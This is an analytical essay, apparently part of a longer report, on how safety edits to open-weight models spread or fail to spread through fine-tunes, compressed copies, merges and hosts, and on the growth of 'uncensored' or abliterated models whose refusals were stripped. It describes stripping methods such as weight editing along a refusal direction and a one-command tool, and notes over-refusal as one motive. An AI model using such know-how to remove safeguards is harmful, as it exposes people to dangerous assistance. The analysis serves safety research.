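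Learning about a fix is also harder with models. Software flaws have standard identifiers and public databases that tools can search automatically. The identifiers also affect how developers respond. Dogecoin's developers quickly released fixes for two flaws that Yi and colleagues reported with official identifiers, but put others without identifiers on a to-do list. There is no such standard database for dangerous behaviour in models. A notice on Heron's download page may not reach the tax firm, and is even less likely to reach the accountant, who may not know that Heron-Tax came from Heron. Neovim has kept up with Vim's fixes without its own warnings, but its developers have deliberately followed Vim for years.

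Software with an unfixed security flaw usually works normally, and an unsafe model likewise seldom fails in a way its owner notices. The two differ more after something goes wrong. A company that suffers a break-in has a strong reason to find the cause and fix it. But if the accountant becomes ill after following bad advice about pills, perhaps nobody will connect the illness with a missing edit to the model.

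Users of a library can usually tell from its version number whether they have a fix, and copying the library does not weaken the fix. Checking a safety edit takes many test questions, and each compression or merge can change the model's answers. It is also harder to test a safety edit for side effects. Many software projects already have tests that a new version must pass. In a trial of Ranger on 252 projects, the compatibility checks proposed version ranges for 179, and 19 of those failed the projects' own tests. The tax firm would have to write its own tests for Heron-Tax.

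A more basic difference is who benefits from the fix. Updating Log4j protects the server's owner from attackers. A safety edit sometimes protects the person who installs it, as the advice about medicines does for the accountant. But many edits restrict the user in order to protect other people, and even well-meaning users may find that the model refuses harmless questions. Someone who wants the dangerous answers has a strong reason not to install the edit. Other things being equal, people will probably adopt restrictive edits less often than software fixes.

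Given the findings about routine updates, this problem is smaller for ordinary users. Most Maven developers did not seem to be acting on the danger, so concern about security cannot explain much of the adoption there. They updated for other reasons and got the fix with the new version. Safety edits released together with capability improvements could spread the same way, as long as people want the new version.

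The exact delays are therefore a poor guide to how long fixes would take to reach models, since the 37 days for Neovim reflects a particular group of developers and a particular kind of work. The findings most likely to apply to models are that intermediaries delay fixes, many copies stay unfixed for years, and automatic updates help most when the user has nothing to decide.

### Cheaper discovery and the same installation work

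The surge in AI-found software flaws in 2026 is a test of what happens when one step in a process takes far less human effort. Flaws are now easier to find, but each fix still has to pass through the remaining steps. A team that can review and install ten updates a month keeps up if it receives eight. If AI tools raise that number to sixteen, the backlog grows by six a month and reaches 72 after a year.

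Delay also becomes more dangerous because attackers can study a fix as soon as it appears and use an open-weight model to build the attack, as in Ament and colleagues' Firefox test. Developers sometimes release a fix without mentioning the flaw, so that users can install it before attackers learn what was wrong. But Hasan and colleagues found that when a silent fix came out before the flaw was public, 88 per cent of the adoptions they could date still happened after the flaw was disclosed.

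AI can also reduce the work in some of the later steps. In 2024, Pan and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to copy fixes from one fork to another. It produced the same change as Neovim's developers for 42 per cent of 310 fixes, and would have cut their editing by 57 per cent. Current models would probably do much better. But a project's developers still have to decide whether to accept the change and then persuade their users to install it.

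A team that dealt with the most widespread flaws first could also protect many users before clearing its backlog. In Maven, nine of the 832 flaws accounted for 39 per cent of the cases in which a project used a vulnerable library, while the median flaw reached only nine projects.

Heron's developer may face the same problem if safety edits become cheap enough to issue every few weeks. Checking one edit on one derivative with Han and Takahashi's tests takes about 10,000 answers. If the developer issued 24 edits a year, the tax firm would have to generate 240,000 answers to check them all, or 40,000 if the developer combined the edits into four releases. But each edit would then wait an average of six weeks for the next release. That is too long for an urgent danger but may be worth it for a minor correction, since projects without automatic updates in Hasan and colleagues' data took a median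 of 110.6 days to adopt a fix after its release.

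## How model versions multiply and how rarely users change them

Heron-Tax is a single derivative, but a popular model can have hundreds, and each may need the same edit. Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 tagged for text generation (Ritch, *Spanner*, 2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) had counted 1.86 million about fifteen months earlier, so the site has grown by roughly 3,000 models a day.

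Most of these models get very little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. More than a million of the 1.88 million models then on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together they made up 2.4 per cent of all downloads. Just 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 per cent. Correcting those 2,875 models would cover about half of all use, as measured by downloads.

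Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because some programs keep fetching old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, repeatedly downloaded a small model called OPT-125M just to test its own code.

### Family trees

Uploaders to Hugging Face can label a model with the name of the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives. Only 18 of them, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes.

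If IBM had issued a safety edit and the makers of those two fine-tunes had both ignored it, the edit could have passed down the tree to at most 16 of the 146 derivatives.

Fine-tunes are much more likely than quantizations or adapters to have derivatives of their own. About 191,000 fine-tunes had a recorded parent. Of these, about 41,000 (21 per cent) were made from another fine-tune, and about 11,000 were at least three rounds of fine-tuning away from the original model. A few models were nearly forty generations down, but in many families most members were made directly from one popular model.

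Merges are much rarer than the other types. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) also found that fine-tuning and quantization were the most common ways of making a derivative, but it relied on model names, and only 17 per cent of the derivatives had names that included the method. It traced 52,227 language models to 299 base models, an average of 175 each.

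The ten largest families that Laufer and colleagues examined grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. If Heron's developer corrects the model before the rapid growth begins, most of the people who later build on it can start from the corrected checkpoint. Once growth has levelled off, the developer has to reach people who have already finished their work and may no longer be paying attention.

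### The work that one edit creates

Suppose that in April Heron's family looks like a small version of Granite's. The developer's model has 5 fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Two of the fine-tunes, Heron-Tax and one for programming, are popular enough that redistributors offer each in 8 compressed formats. Somebody has also merged these two, and the merge comes in 8 compressed formats. The family then has 43 derivatives.

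| Part of the family | Copies | Work needed after the April edit |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies of Heron | 13 | Compress the corrected checkpoint and test |
| Fine-tunes | 5 | Add the weight difference or repeat the training, then test |
| Compressed copies of two fine-tunes | 16 | Wait for the corrected fine-tune, compress it and test |
| Merge of the two fine-tunes | 1 | Wait for both, merge them again and test |
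| Compressed copies of the merge | 8 | Wait for the new merge, compress it and test |

A redistributor can easily rebuild the 37 compressed copies with a script. Rebuilding the five fine-tunes and the merge requires decisions from as many as six people, who may never have heard of one another. The person who made the merge could save time by adding the missing part of the edit directly to it.

Delays add up as a correction passes from each model to the ones built from it. If each developer takes three weeks to update once their source model is corrected, the corrected fine-tunes appear after three weeks, the new merge after six and its compressed copies after nine.

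One missing maintainer can affect 18 of the 43 derivatives. If the tax firm has closed, nobody corrects Heron-Tax, so its eight compressed copies stay as they are. The merge and its eight copies can get the edit only through the merge's other parent. Anyone is free to publish a corrected Heron-Tax, but it would appear under a different account, and the accountant would have to find it.

Testing takes the most work. Han and Takahashi's tests need about 10,000 answers per derivative, or about 430,000 for the whole family. Redistributors can reduce this by starting with the riskiest formats, such as the accountant's 4-bit file.

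### Licences and download pages

A licence could in principle pass safety obligations from a model to its derivatives. The Gemma licence in Laufer and colleagues' data banned certain uses of Google's model and required anyone who passed on the model or a derivative to include the agreement. But when derivatives of Gemma had a different licence from their parent, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

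Of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 15 per cent had different licences. The changes were mostly from commercial and restrictive licences to more permissive ones or ones that require derivatives to stay open. If each generation had an independent 15 per cent chance of changing the licence, 61 per cent of models three generations down would still have the original.

A new licence label does not necessarily release anyone from the original terms, and some uploaders probably picked a familiar licence from a menu. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers value openness more than they fear legal action. A company that reads only the derivative's label may never learn what the original developer required.

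Derivatives also tend to have shorter model cards, the texts that describe models on their download pages. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Fine-tuning software often writes these cards, which contain little information about how the model behaves.

This makes a model card a poor way to announce a safety edit. Heron's developer can add a warning about medicines to its own page in April, but the tax firm wrote the Heron-Tax page in February. Unless the firm updates its page, a redistributor who reads only that page will not see the warning.

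### Projects that add models instead of replacing them

Many people use a model through a program whose developers chose it. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied how often such choices change. They followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. After excluding releases from before a project used any model, they compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases. The models changed in 406 of these pairs and the libraries in 1,073.

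| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with any change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Share of changes that were additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | not measured | 38.9% |

Models thus changed a little more than a third as often as libraries. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the library figures include updates to newer versions and the model figures do not. But Banyongrakkul and colleagues also found that developers added models less often than libraries. Among the lines of development that added any, the typical one added a model every 3.75 releases and a library every two.

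Projects tended to accumulate models. In projects where the number of models grew, it typically doubled, and 41 per cent of these projects never removed or replaced one. Some of this growth came from using an existing model in a new part of the program, which also counted as an addition.

Replacements matter most for safety edits, because if Heron's developer published the corrected checkpoint under a new name, each project would have to replace the old model with the new one. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found replacements in only 25 of the 2,814 transitions. They probably missed some, because they counted a replacement only when the old model disappeared and the new one appeared in the same file and commit. They would also have missed a project that added a new model and sent it most requests but left the old one in the code.

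The projects gave reasons for 328 of the changes to their models. Of these, 120 added new functions and 107 dealt with weak testing, often by adding a second model to check the first or a tiny one to speed up tests. Only 39 responded to upstream changes, such as a new version or the end of support. The study did not cover safety updates, and none of its five main groups of reasons concerned a model's refusals or harmful answers.

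Libraries change for different reasons than models do. In a sample of library changes, 37 of the 60 with a stated reason dealt with compatibility. Developers often have to update a library because something else has stopped working with it, but an old weights file usually keeps working. Safety edits are therefore less likely to spread through routine updates, the way many security fixes do in Maven. Even if the edit comes with a better model, a project can add that model for a new task and keep the old one for everything else.

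These projects were mature and written mainly in Python, and they most often added bert-base-uncased, an early model for analysing text rather than chatting. Developers of chat applications may switch models much more often, because their users notice when a rival offers a better one.

### Moving names and pinned versions

Banyongrakkul and colleagues' method could not detect new weights published under an old name. Each model on Hugging Face has its own Git repository, and a program that loads a model by name normally gets the latest commit. It can instead pin the model by specifying a revision, so that it gets the same files every time.

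Few projects pin their models to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 applications, as they stood in February 2024, that use models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. Only 47 of them, or 12 per cent, specified a version of any model. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 projects that use language models, including hosted ones, and found at least one unpinned model in 55 per cent. A hand check of a sample found that about 87 per cent of the cases flagged by the automatic search were correct. The two studies' percentages measure different things, but unpinned models were common in both.

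Hugging Face has no official version numbering system, and developers usually give each release its own repository. Ajibode and colleagues found 148 different naming practices among the 52,227 language models they studied. Some names included numbers that looked like software versions, but major and minor versions did not differ significantly in the kinds of change they contained. About 41 per cent of changes to weight files appeared in neither the name nor the documentation.

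Heron's developer therefore has two main options in April. It can replace the weights in the existing repository, and every program that loads Heron by name will get the edit the next time it downloads the model. If projects that use Heron resemble those in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, at least 88 per cent of them would need no change to their code. The developer can instead create a new repository called Heron-1.1, but then users won't get the edit until they change the name in their programs.

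Replacing the weights reaches more users, but people who have tested the old version may not want it to change. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend pinning a model version because otherwise a program can start giving different answers even though nobody has changed its code, which makes the cause hard to find. Replacement would also spread a faulty edit as quickly as a good one.

A hospital that needs stability can pin the version it has tested, but it then has to watch for safety edits and update to each new version manually. The old weights also stay in the repository's history unless the developer removes them, so anyone who wants to avoid a safety edit can download an earlier version.

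Pinning can be very strict. *ASCENT* (2026) pins each model in its experiments to a particular revision. For most of the models, the researchers also recorded a hash of every weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The software recalculates the hashes before loading these models and stops if one does not match. This guarantees that the weights have not changed since the researchers recorded the hashes, so any flaws they had then are still there.

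Dependabot can propose library updates because projects list their libraries in standard files, but no such file is widely used for models. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, 59 per cent of the applications named their models only in the program code, and 21 per cent listed all of them somewhere else. A tool that proposed safety edits would first have to identify the models each project uses, and some projects choose a model only when the program runs.

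### Compressed copies and hosting companies

Replacing Heron's weights does not change the accountant's copy, which came from a redistributor's repository. Copies like this make up a large share of downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models in compressed formats, had 16.4 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen account had 4.6 per cent. A few busy redistributors could therefore spread an edit further than most developers can on their own.

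It can be hard to tell whether a redistributor has rebuilt a copy after the parent model changes, because the label linking a derivative to its parent gives the parent's name but not its revision. If Heron's developer replaces the weights in April, compressed copies made in March and May both carry the label "Heron". The dates in the repository's history help, but a redistributor might have compressed an old download in May.

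Research on a related problem suggests that some copies will fall behind. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on GitHub, where developers keep their training code, with activity on the Hugging Face pages where they publish the models. It covered 904 models in 325 families. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. In 39 per cent of the families, activity on the two sites overlapped little and came with long delays, often because work continued on one site after it had stopped on the other.

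Developers of one Indonesian language model made many changes on GitHub in July and August 2020, but the model's Hugging Face page did not change from late June until 22 September, and even then it received only a few of those changes. In many of these families, the same people could update both sites. A redistributor has no such connection to the developer and may not know that anything has changed. The study compared the timing of changes without tracing individual changes, and it did not cover compressed copies. Redistributors may also be faster than these developers, because rebuilding a compressed file is routine.

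Copies can also remain available after the original is gone. When Ritch wanted to test the model MPT-7B, its developer's version was no longer on Hugging Face, but another user's copy still was. The same would happen if Heron's developer deleted the February checkpoint, and people who found the copy might not realise the developer had withdrawn the original.

A hosting company picks a checkpoint, often compresses it and offers it to customers under a name such as "Heron". If the host switches to the corrected checkpoint, all its customers get the edit at once, as they would with a closed model. Otherwise, they keep getting the February version under the same name. A host that handles half of all Heron queries therefore decides whether half of Heron's use is protected.

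Two hosts can also offer different models under one name. One may run the corrected Heron at 16 bits and the other the February version at 4 bits. Even if both ran the same checkpoint, compressing it to 4 bits could change which requests it refuses. Customers never receive the weights, so they cannot compare hashes as the software for *ASCENT* does. A host could include the revision and the number of bits in the model's name, and always use that name for the same version. Customers would then know which version the host claims to run, but those who chose the February one would have to switch to another name to get the edit.

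## Who keeps safety behaviour and who strips it

A copy of Heron may lack its safety behaviour because of a delay, an accident or deliberate removal. Some people strip out a model's refusals and upload the result to Hugging Face, where others compress it and pass it on. These stripped models are easier to count than copies that missed an edit, because their makers usually advertise what they did. Researchers have made three large counts of them.

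### Three counts of stripped models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, gathered 17,104 language models from Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They mapped each model's links to its parents and training data, then trained a classifier on 2,436 models whose descriptions made clear whether they were uncensored. The classifier could label a model uncensored even when its download page did not mention safety, if someone had made it by fine-tuning an uncensored parent on toxic text. It labelled 11,598 models uncensored.

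The figure of 11,598 is too high as a count of stripped models, because the definition behind it covered any model without proper safeguards, including some that nobody had ever trained to refuse. Five of the ten most downloaded models on the list are early base models of this kind: Mistral-7B-v0.1, GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo. Those five had about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the list's total.

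In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for similar words and found 8,608 repositories. One of the search terms was "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that play characters in stories but still refuse dangerous requests.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the clearest breakdown. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates uploaded since January 2024. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant and classed the rest as 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

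| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 1 July 2025 | 9 September 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| Sorting method | Classifier using family links | Keywords and filters | GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| What inflates the total | Models that never had safety training | Some role-play models | Datasets |

The first and last totals are close even though 10a Labs searched eight months later, because it used a narrower definition and ignored models from before 2024. Most of the repositories in both counts are compressed copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues' count falls to about 2,950 models, and 10a Labs' to 4,018 originals and merges. These smaller figures are better for estimating how many times people have stripped a model, while the larger ones are better for judging how easy it is to find a stripped model that runs on a laptop.

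All three counts rely largely on what uploaders wrote, so they miss stripped models whose names give no sign of it. They also miss private copies and models on most other hosting sites.

### How much the stripped models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, because a label such as "uncensored" does not prove that a model will answer dangerous questions. The modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, which 10a Labs cites, gave a figure of 74.1 per cent for the modified models.

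The comparison group has only five models. One of them, a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model, complied with 39 per cent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. Sokhansanj chose the 20 modified models to cover many families and favoured large, recent ones, so they may not resemble the thousands of other modified models.

Lin and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing uncensored models with their own parent models. They picked 12 models made by each of four methods and gave them and their parents 55 harmful prompts. The figures are the percentages of prompts that the models answered without a refusal.

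| How the maker produced the model | Parent models | Uncensored models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6 | 77.6 |
| Editing the weights to remove refusal | 12.5 | 68.0 |
| Merging | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Compression | 71.9 | 68.1 |

The first two methods strip a model that used to refuse. With the other two, most of the change was already present in the parent models. Compression hardly affected the rate. Rounding could bring refusals back, as it brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge in Zhang and colleagues' unlearning tests, but there is little sign of that here. Compression sometimes weakens safety edits but seems to leave stripping intact, which puts safety edits at a disadvantage. However, the evidence covers only twelve models per method, and the test counted any answer without a known refusal phrase, even a useless one.

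Stripped models still refuse some requests. A person who wants a particular dangerous answer may have to try several copies, which is easy when there are thousands.

### Before and after a one-command tool

Stripping a model was already cheap before late 2025. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-weight model for less than $200. But it took programming skill and some knowledge of how language models work.

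In November 2025, models stripped of their safety behaviour with a new tool began to appear on Hugging Face. The tool, by the late German programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, reduced the work to a single command. It builds on research that aimed to understand how refusal works. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 chat models depended on one direction in the model's internal state. The law firm Akerman describes a Financial Times investigation in which a journalist used Weidmann's tool to strip Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

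The tool's release is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of making stripping easier. According to 10a Labs, people uploaded about 89 new stripped originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably caused much of this increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5 per cent of that month's new originals. Only 48.7 per cent of its users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning. One account modified 72 different base models in 79 days.

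But the tool explains only part of the increase. In the first months of 2026 it accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. If that share held for the whole period after its release, about 183 of the 338 monthly models came from the tool and 155 from other or unidentified methods, which is still about three quarters more than the earlier 89. The tool's true share could be higher, because 21 per cent of all originals had no recorded method and the makers of another 17 per cent did not name the tool they used. Some people who used the new tool might also have stripped the same models by an older method if it had not existed.

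The tool may not explain the whole increase. An average over 22 months hides any growth during that period, so the rate just before the tool's release may have been well above 89. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models of all kinds, including copies, had already grown from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj noticed that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025 and linked this to a shortage of notable new model releases, so a run of popular models that winter would have raised the numbers even without the tool. Some early stripped models had probably disappeared before 10a Labs searched for them, which would also make the earlier rate look too low.

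A better test would compare the number of stripped models with the number of ordinary fine-tunes of the same base models, month by month. If ordinary fine-tunes had also nearly quadrupled, the tool would explain much less of the increase in stripped models.

Counts of model names are a rougher measure of the same growth. Hugging Face listed about 600 models as "abliterated" in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In September, *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) found 8,159 with the word in their names. These figures include copies as well as originals, and part of the rise may reflect people switching from the label "uncensored" to "abliterated".

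### Applications grew earlier

To measure how widely stripped models are used, 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that run, recommend or default to an uncensored model. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Weidmann's tool appeared.

10a Labs attributes the growth to easier installation. Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a user's own computer, was maturing at the time. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14 per cent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Of the applications, 499 use a single family of uncensored models, Dolphin, mainly because Ollama offers it by default.

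This fits how people choose software. A developer who wants a model that won't refuse needs one that works and is easy to install, and gains nothing from a four-hundredth alternative. But the timing alone does not prove that Ollama caused the growth, because open-weight models also improved a great deal during 2025 and AI coding tools made all kinds of applications quicker to write. The data end in early March 2026, so they exclude any applications built later with newly stripped models.

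Easier stripping may affect how soon stripped models appear more than how many appear. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on 31 August the Palo Alto startup Abliteration launched a version without many of the usual safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). A developer who hopes a new model's refusals will at least delay misuse may therefore gain only a few weeks.

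### Copies that outlast the original

On average, other people repackage each stripped original 2.4 times in compressed formats. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each, while everyone else's averaged about two. Many obscure models presumably have no copies.

The people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers also repackaged models. Stripping is spread across many producers, 61 per cent of whom published just one model. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the 8,164 compressed copies and the largest alone making 36 per cent.

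These redistributors can spread stripped models without having any particular interest in them. The largest account takes public requests, which had led to about 3,000 discussions by the time of the study. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models, and the 364 stripped ones were a small part of its work. The same automated process could compress the corrected Heron within hours of a request. But the accountant doesn't know to request it, as people who want a stripped model do, because she has never heard of the April edit.

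Suppose someone uploads a stripped version of Heron, and two redistributors each post a compressed copy. If Hugging Face then removes the original upload, both copies stay up, and both are easier to run on a laptop than the original was. Removing one redistributor's account would still leave the other copy. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on their list had also spread to five other hosting platforms. Nobody can delete the files that users have already saved.

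The second-largest redistributor's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. The account had published 936 compressed copies, 11 per cent of the total. 10a Labs states that these still exist as copies elsewhere, but does not say how many. Some probably vanished, especially those of unpopular models that nobody else had repackaged.

How much people rely on compressed copies is also uncertain. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5 per cent of stripped repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. Yet the largest redistributor, which publishes mainly compressed files, had 21.5 per cent of all the downloads. These results are hard to reconcile, possibly because Sokhansanj left a third of the repositories out of the analysis of formats. Either way, if the original model disappears, compressed copies keep the stripped version available to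 people with ordinary computers.

### Stripped models as a share of the total

None of these counts means much without a total to compare it with. Leaving out the datasets, 10a Labs found 12,182 stripped models, copies and merges. Hugging Face listed 441,895 text-generation models in November 2026. The share is therefore

12,182 / 441,895 ≈ 2.8 per cent

The two numbers come from dates more than eight months apart. In early 2026, people were uploading at most 1,077 stripped models and copies a month. If they had continued at that rate until late November, the total would have reached about 21,400, or 4.8 per cent. Guézennec's narrower count from September gives 1.8 per cent. The numerator and denominator also don't match exactly, because some compressed copies may lack the text-generation label. Still, the share is probably below 5 per cent for models whose names or descriptions reveal the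 stripping.

Downloads give a similar impression. The stripped models in Sokhansanj's count together had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Figures were missing for about a tenth of the stripped models, but these would have to be unusually popular to change the comparison much.

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) also reports millions of downloads for stripped models. Orr's company, Alice, has a commercial interest in the problem because it tests AI models for safety, but the number is plausible. It is less striking when compared with the total downloads of a single Qwen model.

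Neither measure counts users, though. Many repositories have hardly any users, and repeated automatic downloads inflate the download counts of some models. A company that starts 50 new cloud servers every day, each of which downloads its own copy of a model, adds 18,250 downloads in a year, while a hobbyist who saves a stripped model to a laptop adds one, even if they use it every evening. Automatic downloads are probably more common for ordinary models, so stripped models could have a larger share of users than of downloads.

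Hosting can make download counts understate how many people use a model, because a company can download it once and serve it to a million customers. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, but that count would not capture use of specialised services such as Abliteration. The evidence therefore indicates that stripped models are a small part of the supply and of downloads, but it doesn't show how many people use them.

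### People who keep the safety behaviour

Less than 5 per cent of text-generation models are openly stripped of their refusals, but the rest are not necessarily safe. Many are base models that nobody trained to refuse, or fine-tunes that lost some of their refusals by accident. The low share does show that most people who modify models have no wish to advertise removing refusals. The tax firm wants a model that knows Dutch tax law and probably never thought about its refusals.

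Most users likewise keep whatever safety behaviour comes with the model they get. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects rarely replaced a model after adopting it, and Dolphin's popularity on Ollama shows that people will also accept an uncensored model when it is the easy option. This inertia helps preserve the refusals that Heron had at release, but it also hinders the spread of the April edit, because users who don't bother to strip a model also tend not to update it.

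There seems to be no published count of people who choose a model because it is safer. Researchers have built safety-strengthened derivatives and adapters such as Han and Takahashi's, but it is unclear how many people outside research use them. Buyers would struggle to compare models on safety. The Combating Terrorism Center points out that public leaderboards rank models on quality and price within hours of release, while developers test safety privately, against their own standards, and need not publish the results. A hospital that wanted the safest version of Heron might have no good way to identify it.

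Of the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues found using uncensored models, 71 per cent also let customers choose a censored or closed model. Customers may pick the censored or closed model because it is more capable and turn to the uncensored one only after a refusal. If so, people cannot be divided neatly into those who keep safety behaviour and those who strip it.

The best-known case of users rejecting a safer version is that of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022, after filtering sexual images out of the training data more strictly than before. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5. But the new version also used a different component to interpret prompts and was worse at imitating named artists, so the filter was only one of their reasons. The company loosened the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. The episode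 suggests that people will stay with an old model if a safer one is worse at what they want to do, but it isn't evidence of how they would respond to a narrow edit, such as Heron's, that leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

### Why people strip models

Uploaders often state what their models are for. Lin and colleagues searched for such statements in the descriptions of the 11,598 models they studied. A model could have several purposes.

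| Stated purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Sexual or dark role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
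| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

Sex and fiction clearly account for a large part of the demand, though the table somewhat inflates their share. The researchers found many of the models by searching for words such as "lewd", and each compressed copy repeats the description of the model it was made from.

The medical and coding models suggest a more ordinary complaint, that aligned models refuse too much. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal usually wants to avoid giving it. Some of the safety edits that Han and Takahashi tested did make models refuse many more harmless requests. Someone who has met enough of these refusals may look for a model that never refuses, even though a slightly more permissive one would have been enough.

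People who fight crime also have uses for stripped models. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that the models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Hugging Face's investigators had a similar need after the break-in of summer 2026.

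Weidmann objected on political grounds, telling NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI models may say and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He compared a model to a search engine, a tool that criminals will use along with everyone else. He also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, the existing distribution of power would become permanent.

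Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is the weaker part of his case, and his concern about concentrated power does not depend on it. Hunter described stripped models that cheerfully praised a user's plan to build a bomb, and worried about the effect on an isolated person. A search engine does not respond to people in that way. The comparison is also less convincing as models become able to carry out tasks, since a list of web pages about software flaws cannot break into a computer. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, said at a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that open models were nearly as good as the best closed ones and were now available without guardrails to anyone, whatever their intentions. However, refusal training does not answer Weidmann's complaint about who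 chooses the rules.

Others strip models to make money. Abliteration advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Volunteers then repackaged that version 73 times, so a commercial product became available for free alongside hobbyists' work.

Criminals and extremists use stripped models too. Michigan Public reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It also reported that a cybercrime forum user recommended Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. They also describe a paid role-play service built on such models that reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual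 abuse.

Estimates of how common malicious use is vary a lot. 10a Labs classed 411 of its 1,643 GitHub applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Lin and colleagues had two security specialists review 229 such applications by hand. They judged most of them benign and only 14, or 6 per cent, malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling; most were sexual, and one imitated Hitler. 10a Labs searched later and more widely, but it relied on an AI model to classify the applications and didn't check a sample. Neither study covers private use, and criminals have little reason to publish applications on GitHub.

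Heron's developer can reduce over-refusal, which is one reason people seek stripped copies. If the April edit makes the model refuse harmless questions about medicines, a pharmacist has a reason to look for a stripped copy, which would also lack Heron's other refusals. A narrower edit would remove that reason, but it wouldn't change the motives of people who object to all refusals on principle or who want help with a crime.

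## What share of copies stays protected when edits are cheap

Every month some copies of Heron gain the April edit, while others lose it because their users strip it out or switch to a version that never had it. A simple calculation can illustrate how these changes affect the share of copies that have the edit over time. All its rates are invented, so the results are not forecasts.

### Three monthly rates

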